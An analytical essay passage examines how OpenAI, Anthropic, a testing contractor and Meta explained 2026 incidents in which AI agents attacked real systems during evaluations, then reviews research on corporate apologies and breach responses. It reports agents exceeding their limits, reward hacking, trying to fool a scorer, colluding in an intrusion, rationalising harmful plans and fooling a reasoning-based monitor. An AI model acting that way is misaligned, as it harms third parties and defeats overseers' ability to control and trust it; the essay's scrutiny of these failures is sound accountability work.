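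If the *Times* is right, these emails are OpenAI's equivalent of the monitoring tool that Larkfield's managers refused to buy. OpenAI did not mention the emails in its August documents.

### A warning shot or an outlier

In the blog post, OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In the technical report, it described the models' misbehaviour as part of "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The second description implies that similar incidents are unlikely, which conflicts with calling the intrusion a warning of more to come.

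The two can be reconciled, since the exact circumstances might be rare even if the models' abilities are not. The report's chapter on security also warns that attackers will soon use groups of agents like these. But OpenAI's own figures don't support calling those circumstances rare. The company listed three: tasks that were impossible to solve, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals.

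OpenAI had reason to expect some impossible tasks, because the test's creators had warned that some might be unsolvable and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also found, looking back, that serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during that model's training.

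These circumstances also made one another more likely. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so mostly the stuck agents looked for help. Three unrelated events that each have a one in ten chance will all coincide one time in a thousand, but if the first tends to cause the other two, the chance is much closer to one in ten. Mowshowitz makes the same objection, that the circumstances did not coincide by chance.

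"Warning shot" is the better description, though it makes the event sound a little less serious than it was, because warning shots are meant to miss and these models hit Hugging Face. The phrase also implies that the lesson is for everyone, and Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, used it in a headline as a warning "to the World". But OpenAI also made commitments that outsiders can partly check. It put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and told staff to pause any activity that sets off its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

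OpenAI's claim that the intrusion was unprecedented is mostly accurate. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* independently called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack by themselves. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people had chosen the targets, which nobody did here. In August, OpenAI described the event more precisely as the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The event's novelty does not mean it was unforeseen. Several of the technical flaws were new, but the lack of monitoring was not, and staff had seen the agents breaking out of their limits since May.

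In its report, OpenAI also described the underlying behaviour, reward hacking, as "a long-standing problem" that affects all current leading models. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score by a route its developers did not intend. OpenAI's description is probably true, but if every company has this problem and OpenAI has studied it for a decade, OpenAI had more reason than most to watch for it.

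### What the models were after

The sharpest factual disagreement is over the models' motive. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test, and that "all evidence" suggested they were focused on solving it. That wording was confident, given that the investigation had linked the two events only the day before.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reached a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, within a scope that OpenAI had set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers days before the attack, within hours of setting up their main message board. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained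 the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

These agents were like a student who already has the answers to an exam and breaks into the school office to find out how teachers catch cheats. For anyone who relies on automated checks of AI systems, this is more worrying than stealing the answers. In the cases METR saw, the agents tried to deceive the scorer rather than people, which agrees with what OpenAI found.

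OpenAI's blog post contains both explanations. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answer, because of what they believed about the scorer. The technical report gives only the first explanation, referring to "stealing the solution to a task, as the models attempted with Hugging Face".

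New evidence can explain why OpenAI's blog post differs from its July statement, but not easily why the technical report differs from the blog post, since OpenAI wrote that METR's work had informed its own analysis. METR's conclusion could also be wrong, because its researchers relied heavily on AI to read the extremely long records and warned that this had probably introduced errors they had not caught. But they had a specific reason for their conclusion, that the agents already had what they were supposedly stealing, and the blog post confirms that they had it.

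METR also reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Neither of OpenAI's August documents gives these totals. In July, OpenAI had referred to "the models" and sometimes "the model", so a reader could easily have pictured two programs rather than hundreds of agents running on two models.

The first explanation persisted after METR published its findings. A day later, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarised those findings but still said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported the correction after METR and Redwood had explained it to the magazine.

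### What the critics found missing

Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI's technical report did not include the prompt (the instructions OpenAI had given the agents), any code, or the agents' messages to one another. Hugging Face had published code in its own account a month earlier, and OpenAI's staff had already shown some of the messages at a security conference on 5 August.

Some of this was available elsewhere on the same day. The blog post quotes agents at length, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and others that refused to join. These quotations reflect badly on OpenAI, and it deserves credit for publishing them. METR described the instructions without reproducing them. Each agent was told to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail.

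Mowshowitz noticed a more serious gap. The report contains no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. Readers can find out what an agent wrote to itself before it attacked Hugging Face, but not why the staff on call on 27 June thought the test could continue, what they knew about the earlier sighting in May, or whether anyone disagreed. METR could not fill this gap, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside its scope. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing these decisions, so the omission may be temporary, but it also described its investigation as "thorough".

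### Whether the agents were "rogue"

By the autumn, many reporters and officials were calling the agents "rogue". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that both adjectives present a series of management decisions as a machine's behavior. They want investigators to begin with the people who set the goals and limits. They also count 64 days between the first warning in May and the shutdown of the last copy of the model in July.

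At the time of the intrusion, OpenAI had asked the agents to practise breaking into software, had removed the usual filters and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning. It later found that the instructions and software in its standard products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI mentions this partly to reassure customers, who use the protected version. The finding is also the best evidence that OpenAI could have controlled the agents much better.

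Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". The agents ignored an explicit instruction about how to do their task, and some recorded doubts about what they were doing but continued. Better controls might not have stopped all of them. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained.

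OpenAI's wording favours the company, but the paper's is slanted against it. OpenAI wrote that staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", which the paper renders as "Monitoring alert overridden". The paper also lists METR's count of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, but METR counted those between 8 and 13 July, on a message board that did not exist in June. Under that date, the figures make the decision to continue look more reckless than the evidence shows.

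OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, after OpenAI's staff had seen them break out of their limits and had let the tests continue. A fair account of the incident would include both the models' actions and the staff's. OpenAI published all of these facts, but its first statement left out the staff's part. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states were looking into the incident, and they can ask about the staff's decision to continue the tests.

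## Anthropic's changed explanation and its contractor's account

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. It found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the tests, which should not have had an internet connection but did.

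Anthropic explained these incidents three times in six weeks. In July it mainly blamed the set-up of the tests. By September it also blamed the models' behaviour, and it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Companies often correct a number, as Okta did, but they less often announce that they had the cause wrong.

### The first explanation

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Later in the text, Anthropic gave the cause as "a misconfiguration" that neither company had known about.

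A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, while a misunderstanding requires two parties with different ideas about something, for example if Irregular, the contractor, had left the internet on deliberately and assumed that Anthropic knew. If neither company knew about the connection, it is hard to see what they misunderstood. Irregular's August report, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, leaves it unclear which mistake occurred. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but also that realistic tests sometimes need it, and it promised clearer documentation "to prevent future misunderstandings".

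Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in a way its developer doesn't want. Anthropic reasoned that Claude, "arguably reasonably", took the real systems for part of the exercise because Anthropic had told it there was no internet.

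Some facts in the same post don't fit this diagnosis well. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company in four separate runs. It recognised each time that the target was real but never stopped for that reason. Another, Claude Mythos 5, wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. Anthropic disclosed both facts, so a careful reader could have doubted the diagnosis in July.

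At the end of the post, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed. It had found them in a "proactive review", and the victims had not noticed them. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Claude had used an open path. Anthropic's newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

The comparison favors Anthropic more than the facts support. Anthropic acted quickly, stopping its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and publishing a week later. But it started the review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest incidents had gone unnoticed since April. It had also reached only two of the three victims, so it could not know whether the third had noticed anything. Although the open path makes Claude look better than OpenAI's models, it reflects worse on the companies that should have closed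 it.

### What "as if" concedes

Near the end of the July post, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed. In keeping with blameless practice, it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone".

"As if" followed by "were" usually introduces something the writer considers untrue. Anthropic's sentence therefore implies that others share the responsibility, but it doesn't specify how much is Anthropic's. The sentence also covers only "the fixes". In it, Anthropic usefully accepts a duty to repair its own processes but doesn't say who should have prevented the incidents.

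The appeal to blameless practice is also a little odd, because that practice is meant to protect employees and Anthropic was writing about another company. Anthropic had already named that company and told readers that the open connection was in its test environment.

Anthropic made more definite concessions elsewhere in the post. It wrote that both companies could have checked the connection beforehand, monitored the tests live and read the records more thoroughly. It also admitted that its prompt had set no limits on where Claude could look, and that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. That is a serious admission, because adding a sentence to the prompt would have taken almost no effort. Anthropic had already published both points it needed to write "We did not check the connection, and we did not tell Claude where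 to stop", which would have been a clearer statement of responsibility than the one with "as if".

### The August revision

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as "a failure of operational security" together with two alignment issues: the models had reasoned towards the conclusion that suited them, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic was still tentative about the first issue, writing that the models "may have" read the evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation.

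Anthropic was much firmer about its own security. "Anthropic's internal security posture was not a contributing factor", it wrote, because the incidents took place in a third party's environment. This is true only if "internal" excludes the tests that Anthropic commissions from others. A few paragraphs later, Anthropic admitted that its big security effort that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment, and in these cases it depended on Irregular for that.

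Anthropic also asked its testing partners to follow new rules, which require them to verify before every test that the environment is closed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the model as it works. They must also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). This last rule corrects a mistake in Anthropic's own prompt. Anthropic was able to set these conditions for its contractors and could have done so before July.

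### Why the diagnosis changed

The fullest revision, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), came on 9 September and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 records in July, but they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests while gathering records for METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation had already improved the company's account.

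Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It covered about 3,400 times as many records as the earlier search, but that figure exaggerates the improvement because Anthropic deliberately included many records with little connection to cybersecurity. The result also depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

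In the September assessment, Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned and described two problems. It defined "biased reasoning" as interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and "recklessness" as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. It changed its view of all three models from July:

| Model | Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's account in September |
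|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Suspected that the internet was real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation | Read the evidence with a strong bias, and may not have fully believed its own conclusion |
| Internal research model | Stopped when it realised that the target was real | Stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew that the target was real and continued | Assumed that it had permission and almost never checked |

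In one of several tests of the claim about Mythos 5, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, while the model had clearly read only 1% that way during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task changed how it interpreted what it saw.

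Next, the researchers edited the record to add signs that the systems were real, shortly before the model committed to its harmful plan, and reran the model from that point. The model acknowledged that the systems might be real more often, with the share of reruns rising from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the plan in roughly 45% of cases, about as often as before. If the model had acted this way because it sincerely mistook the systems for a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed what it did.

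The model's belief about whether the target was real still had some effect. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the target was on the live public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 apparently stopped only when it was nearly certain that the target was real, but it should have stopped unless it was nearly certain that the target was simulated.

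The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note (27% of cases, compared with 13%). Anthropic called this effect small and described the results from tools that inspect the model's internal workings as weak evidence. It found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading. The tests are better evidence that the model was biased than that it was lying.

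A separate case supports the same conclusion. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a test in which it had deliberately given models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. An accidental connection cannot explain this behaviour, so by Kelley's reasoning it must have another cause. One possibility is unclear instructions, because AISI had not told the models how they could use the internet.

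Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Haste is a better excuse for a thin analysis than for a confident conclusion, since Anthropic could have written that it did not yet know why the models had carried on.

After Anthropic revised its explanation, its *System Card* (2026) for its next models, published on 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing the uncertainty that the incidents had created.

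### Reassurances that remained

In September, Anthropic still said that its models had pursued only the tasks it gave them, had not worked together and had not tried to hide what they did. These are real differences from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which hundreds of agents cooperated. None of Anthropic's production models repeated that attack in a simplified simulation of it.

Anthropic's claim that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, is less well supported. In simulated software work unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60% of runs, and Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was not unique to cyber settings. The researchers designed these tasks to be impossible within the limits, so the figure doesn't apply to everyday use. It does weaken July's contrast with OpenAI,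 because Claude may have used an open path simply because there was one.

In July Anthropic had also written that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. When it tested them, it found that the cyberattack filters would have stopped the three original incidents. A different monitor, which reviews records afterwards for reckless behaviour, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic had also mistakenly believed the model in its first post. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the records, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

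Anthropic added that these were not new kinds of misalignment, because it had described milder forms in earlier reports. This may reassure readers who fear that models are developing unknown faults. It also means Anthropic knew about the weakness before it ran the tests.

The September assessment still places the "proximate cause" in "a third-party evaluation environment", but it also describes two causes closer to Anthropic. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. When researchers later gave the internal research model a working way to quit, it quit every time within four steps of losing its original target. A working quit command might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents.

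The other cause was Anthropic's decision to leave out training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

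People at Anthropic weighed usability against a small warning sign and chose usability. Of everything in the three posts, this decision comes closest to the Larkfield managers' refusal to buy the monitoring tool. Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it. But the decision appears only in a late section on training. In the introduction, Anthropic reports that it "could not identify a single root cause" for the biased reasoning, and a reader who stopped there would not learn about the decision.

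### The contractor's account

In its August report, Irregular wrote that all the disclosures after 30 July concerned "the same underlying issue" and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", for which it had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July post, in which the company said that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only that OpenAI and Meta, which also disclosed incidents, had encountered the same scenario as one of Anthropic's models. But Irregular wrote mainly about that scenario and left out the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. The AI Incident Database lists the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases as separate entries on its *Irregular* page.

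Shortly after its claim about a single issue, Irregular wrote that standards for internet access were "related to many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying "Both cannot be true." I think both can be true, because the second statement probably includes incidents at AISI and OpenAI that had nothing to do with Irregular. Woodward's stronger point is that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." If a landlord's faulty lock lets burglars into four flats, there have been four burglaries, even though they share a cause. Irregular got the smaller number by counting causes instead of incidents.

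Woodward also noticed that Irregular had described the name clash in three ways. It blamed "human oversight", noted that the real address "was not widely known", and warned that new addresses can appear after a test has been designed. He argued that only one of these can be the actual cause. The first two are compatible, since people overlook obscure addresses more easily, although a simple search of registered addresses finds those too. The third would be a different kind of failure. Irregular did not say whether the address already existed when it designed the test, which matters because one of its main remedies, checking the names again before each run, helps most with addresses that appear later.

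Irregular wrote that it had "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached". Its customers are AI companies, and the models had broken into other people's systems, so the statement offers no reassurance to the people whose systems were breached. Woodward thought the statement was probably true but misleading in context.

His broadest complaint was that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the report. Irregular gave no dates for its repairs and no total number of incidents. It wrote that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but readers cannot calculate the number of incidents without knowing how many simulations there were. A spokesperson would not "go into further details" when asked whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

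Some of the criticism was inaccurate. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether anyone had notified the victims, but Irregular's post includes the sentence "We also ensured that the affected parties were notified." Irregular also had reasons to be discreet. It held confidential information about competing customers and wrote that it had waited for them to disclose first.

Irregular's report was favorable to those customers. Irregular wrote that the models "believed they were in simulated environments", a claim Anthropic withdrew for Mythos 5 a few weeks later. It also argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have broken into such a poorly protected site. But this confuses ability with willingness. By Irregular's own account, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. In Anthropic's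 later simulations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for Anthropic's other models.

### Three customers describe one contractor

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had models that reached the internet through Irregular's tests, and they described Irregular's part differently.

By using the word "misunderstanding," Anthropic presented the error as mutual, and its July post listed precautions that both companies had neglected. In August and September, however, it referred only to a "third-party" environment or partner, without naming Irregular. This spared Irregular some embarrassment, but by repeating "third-party," Anthropic still reminded readers that the environment was not its own.

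In its account of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) named Irregular, thanked it for its partnership and blamed "a misconfiguration in the testing environment", without saying who had misconfigured it. OpenAI also attributed the incidents partly to the "advancing capabilities" of recent models and presented them as a challenge for the whole industry. But it reported that the connection was open by mistake and that the model had used a basic weakness, which doesn't support much emphasis on capabilities. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests, which implies that it could have managed these better.

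Meta gave the bluntest explanation. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The phrase "by Irregular" names the agent that OpenAI left out, so Meta's sentence does best on the recoverability test. But Meta identified only the contractor's error, not any check that it should have made itself, and added that the same thing had happened to other companies.

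Irregular answered that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular and Meta both played down the incident by pointing to earlier ones, though it was presumably the first for the company that Meta's model broke into. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta would not give more details, according to WUWM (2026).

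Meta still faced questions after the contractor was named. In an August letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about Meta's own containment, its ability to detect unusual activity and its rules for testing models with weaker safeguards. These are sensible questions, because Irregular's mistake explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why Meta failed to notice or why the model attacked what it found there.

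The same division applies to Anthropic. Irregular had the most direct control over the connection, and three customers had the same problem, which suggests that the fault lay in its environment. But Anthropic chose the contractor, wrote the prompt and trained the models. Anthropic's July account was mostly about the connection, responsibility for which it shared with Irregular, while its September account was mostly about the models, for which Irregular had no responsibility.

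Neither company has explained who left the connection open or what each had told the other about it. METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents, with access to Anthropic's records and employees, but had published no findings on them by early December. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the company's broader risk assessment. The review relied only on Anthropic's own report, so it can't confirm or correct the company's account of the incidents. Anthropic has not mentioned METR having access to Irregular's records or staff, which might reveal who left the connection open.

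## What the wording does to readers, customers and investors

Meta's and Anthropic's models both reached the internet through the same contractor's tests. Meta blamed the contractor, while Anthropic eventually blamed its own models and training as well. Researchers have tried to measure which approach serves a company better, but they mostly study whole responses, such as a denial or an apology, rather than single verbs like those in the story of Mrs Smith and her candle.

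### How much a response can change

Earlier tests of Coombs's theory, which matches a company's response to how responsible the public thinks it is, gave mixed results. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies published between 1990 and early 2015. The more responsible people held an organisation, the worse they rated its reputation (a correlation of -0.54). Response strategy had a weaker correlation with reputation, 0.23. Responsibility can therefore account for about 29% of the variation in reputation and response strategy for about 5%, based on the squares of the correlations.

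An effect that explains 5% of the variance is not negligible. If half the readers in an experiment saw a well-matched response and half did not, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that the groups' average ratings of the company differed by almost half a standard deviation. A random reader from the first group would rate the company higher than a random reader from the second about 63% of the time.

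The larger correlation, between perceived responsibility and reputation, may matter more for how companies write. If Larkfield can persuade patients that a break-in was beyond its control, they will hold it less responsible. The cause it names could then help its reputation more than the apology that follows. Ma and Zhan's averages can't confirm this, because a correlation doesn't show that changing perceived responsibility changes reputation.

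The link between response and reputation also varied a lot around the average, depending on the type of crisis, the story participants read, who the participants were and how researchers measured reputation. In a reply, *Reflections on a meta-analysis*, Coombs accepted that the results help identify the theory's limits, including cases where companies have better options than following it.

A later meta-analysis, *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, covers 13 studies with 5,650 participants. Across these studies, companies' responses improved attitudes and intentions towards them by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). But the companies were answering possible falsehoods, such as rumours and fake news, so the figure is weak evidence about companies whose failure was real, such as one that left a server open.

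### Apologise or deny

An apology admits guilt, which should lower trust, and promises better conduct, which should raise it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, proposed that which effect is stronger depends on the accusation. They showed 200 students a filmed interview with an accountant applying for a job. The interviewer had heard that she once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, a failure of competence, and in the other of understating the income deliberately, a failure of integrity. She either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

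A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, leaving out the cases in which she was innocent.

| Accusation | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Willingness to hire after apology | Willingness to hire after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence, no ruling | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
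| Dishonesty, no ruling | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Incompetence, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When there was no ruling, apologising for incompetence raised the job candidate's integrity rating by about 0.9 standard deviations compared with denying it. Denying dishonesty raised it by about 1.3 compared with apologising. The gaps in willingness to hire her were smaller, about 0.2 and 0.6. Kim and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that one mistake reveals little about ability, because competent people sometimes fail, while most people assume that only a dishonest person cheats.

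A false denial could still hurt her chances of being hired, although these results seem to favor lying. When the ruling confirmed that she had cheated, students' willingness to hire her was 4.07 if she had confessed and 2.82 if she had denied it. Hiring is the measure closest to a customer's decision to stay or leave. Students rated her integrity about equally low in both cases, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the false denial did her virtually no harm on most measures. A false denial of incompetence hurt her on both measures in the table.

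Neither response fully restored trust. In a pilot with other students, her integrity rating fell from 5.11 to 2.14 after the accusation of dishonesty, and denial raised it only to 4.39. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) tested refusals to confirm or deny an accusation in two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries. Refusing was a poor response to both kinds of accusation, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises change.

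Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) compared denial with apology in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. They gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles accusing an invented energy company of bribing foreign officials. In one version the evidence was weak, and in the other a hidden camera had filmed an official taking a bribe from one of the company's executives. The researchers expected apology to work better when the evidence was strong, but students still rated the company higher on integrity and concern for others when it denied the accusation. Denial did no worse than apology on the company's perceived ability or on students' willingness to trust it.

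Fuoli and colleagues also suggest that earlier experiments mostly favoured apology because many used plane crashes or faulty products, where readers probably suspected incompetence and the company couldn't plausibly deny what had happened. A reputation researcher in ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation* (2021) likewise reports that apologies worked only when a crisis threatened a firm's reputation for ability.

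The question is not settled. Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Corporate apologies are effective because reform signals are weighted more heavily than culpability signals* that people give more weight to an apology's promise of reform than to its admission of guilt. Fuoli and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, and their students never learned how the investigation ended. A real company that denies bribery may later have to face a verdict.

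### Why carelessness is the safer confession

Kim and colleagues compared two versions of a scenario in which an accountant filed the same tax return for different reasons. Whether an apology would help her depended on the reason. They point out that many real breaches of trust are similarly ambiguous.

This gives Larkfield a reason to admit to a "misconfiguration", which sounds like incompetence, and to apologise warmly for it. The refusal of the monitoring tool raises a harder question, whether managers knowingly put patients' records at risk to save money. These experiments suggest that apologising for that decision would help the company much less, though patients have a stronger claim to hear about it. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives put speed ahead of better monitoring, which raises a similar question about motive that an admission of missed signals does not answer.

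Experiments also suggest that it matters whom a company blames. *Crisis response strategy manipulation* found that blaming someone inside the organisation damaged it significantly more than blaming an outsider. On that evidence, Meta made a better choice in blaming Irregular, an outsider, than Equifax's former chief executive did in blaming an employee. The paper also found that an explicit apology worked better than an implicit one, and better still with corrective action. Anthropic's promise to act "as if the responsibility were ours alone" is at best an implicit apology.

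### Telling the story first

A company can also announce bad news before journalists do, which researchers call stealing thunder. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports an experiment in which this worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. That condition may be hard to meet when a disclosure also advertises the company's products, as OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face intrusion did.

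A company's earlier reputation could matter too. *Should the shady steal thunder?* divided 273 Dutch participants among eight versions of a crisis that varied who broke the news, whether the organisation had a good reputation, and whether it had sold a harmful product or behaved immorally. That leaves about 34 people per version, and a comparison of two groups that small would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. If the study found no advantage for one kind of company, that would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

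### What customers want after a breach

Studies of data breaches disagree about whether customers want an apology or something more substantial. University of Arkansas researchers found that an apology alone was enough for customers and that adding compensation did not change their attitudes, according to the university's *After a Data Breach, How Should Companies Respond?* Corrective action alone was not enough. Varun Grover, one of the researchers, called it "the bare bones expectation". They also found that a response's effect depended on how soon it came, and that the negative effects of a breach disappeared after six months.

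Wu and Cui's *The Role of Publics' Forgiveness in Crisis Communication* reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment with 800 people about an information security crisis. Compensation and corrective action won more forgiveness than apologies and expressions of concern. The two studies measured different things, since a customer can keep using a service without forgiving the company. The effects in Wu and Cui's experiment also depended on how serious the crisis was and how satisfied people had been beforehand, so neither study supports a general rule.

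Generous compensation can also backfire. After hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation Network, researchers asked affected customers what compensation they expected and how they viewed what they received. The University of Arkansas' *Meeting Customer Expectations Critical in Response to Data Breach, Study Finds* reports that customers were less inclined to buy again if the compensation fell short of their expectations or exceeded them. Hartmut Hoehle, one of the researchers, thinks an excessive offer makes customers suspect that the company is hiding something worse.

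The broadest later study is Nikkhah and Grover's *Strategizing Responses to Data Breaches* (2024), which surveyed 849 people using eight breach scenarios, then examined sales and share prices after 307 real breaches between 2006 and 2022. Customers cared whether the cause was inside or outside the company and whether the company could have controlled it, but investors did not. If that is right, a phrase such as "a sophisticated attacker" can help a company with customers but does little for its share price. Nikkhah and Grover recommend matching the response to the breach instead of always paying for the most expensive one. This is good for a company's budget but not necessarily for the people whose data was taken.

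### What moves the share price

Researchers usually measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved with the rest of the market over a few days, and attribute the difference from its actual movement to the news. *Hacking corporate reputations* reports falls of 1% to 1.5% around data breaches. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $100 million to $150 million, and the wording of its announcement can explain only part of that loss.

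*Apologize or justify*, an event study, found that apologising for a breach hurt the share price, while justifying the breach had no effect or a positive one. This is not clear evidence that deflection works, because companies don't apologise at random. In the letters Bisogni studied, the cause of a breach affected whether the company apologised, and companies may also apologise more often when they know the damage is serious.

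If companies apologise more often after serious breaches, apologies could appear to lower share prices even if the wording has no effect. Suppose serious breaches cut a share price by 3% and minor ones by 1%, and the two kinds are equally common. If companies apologise after 80% of serious breaches and 20% of minor ones, share prices will fall by an average of 2.6% at companies that apologise and 1.4% at the others. The apology would appear to account for the difference of 1.2 percentage points. Researchers can adjust for the number of records stolen, but not for what only the company knows. Investors may also take an apology as a sign that the company expects to lose in court, in which case they are reacting to the lawsuit and not to the apology.

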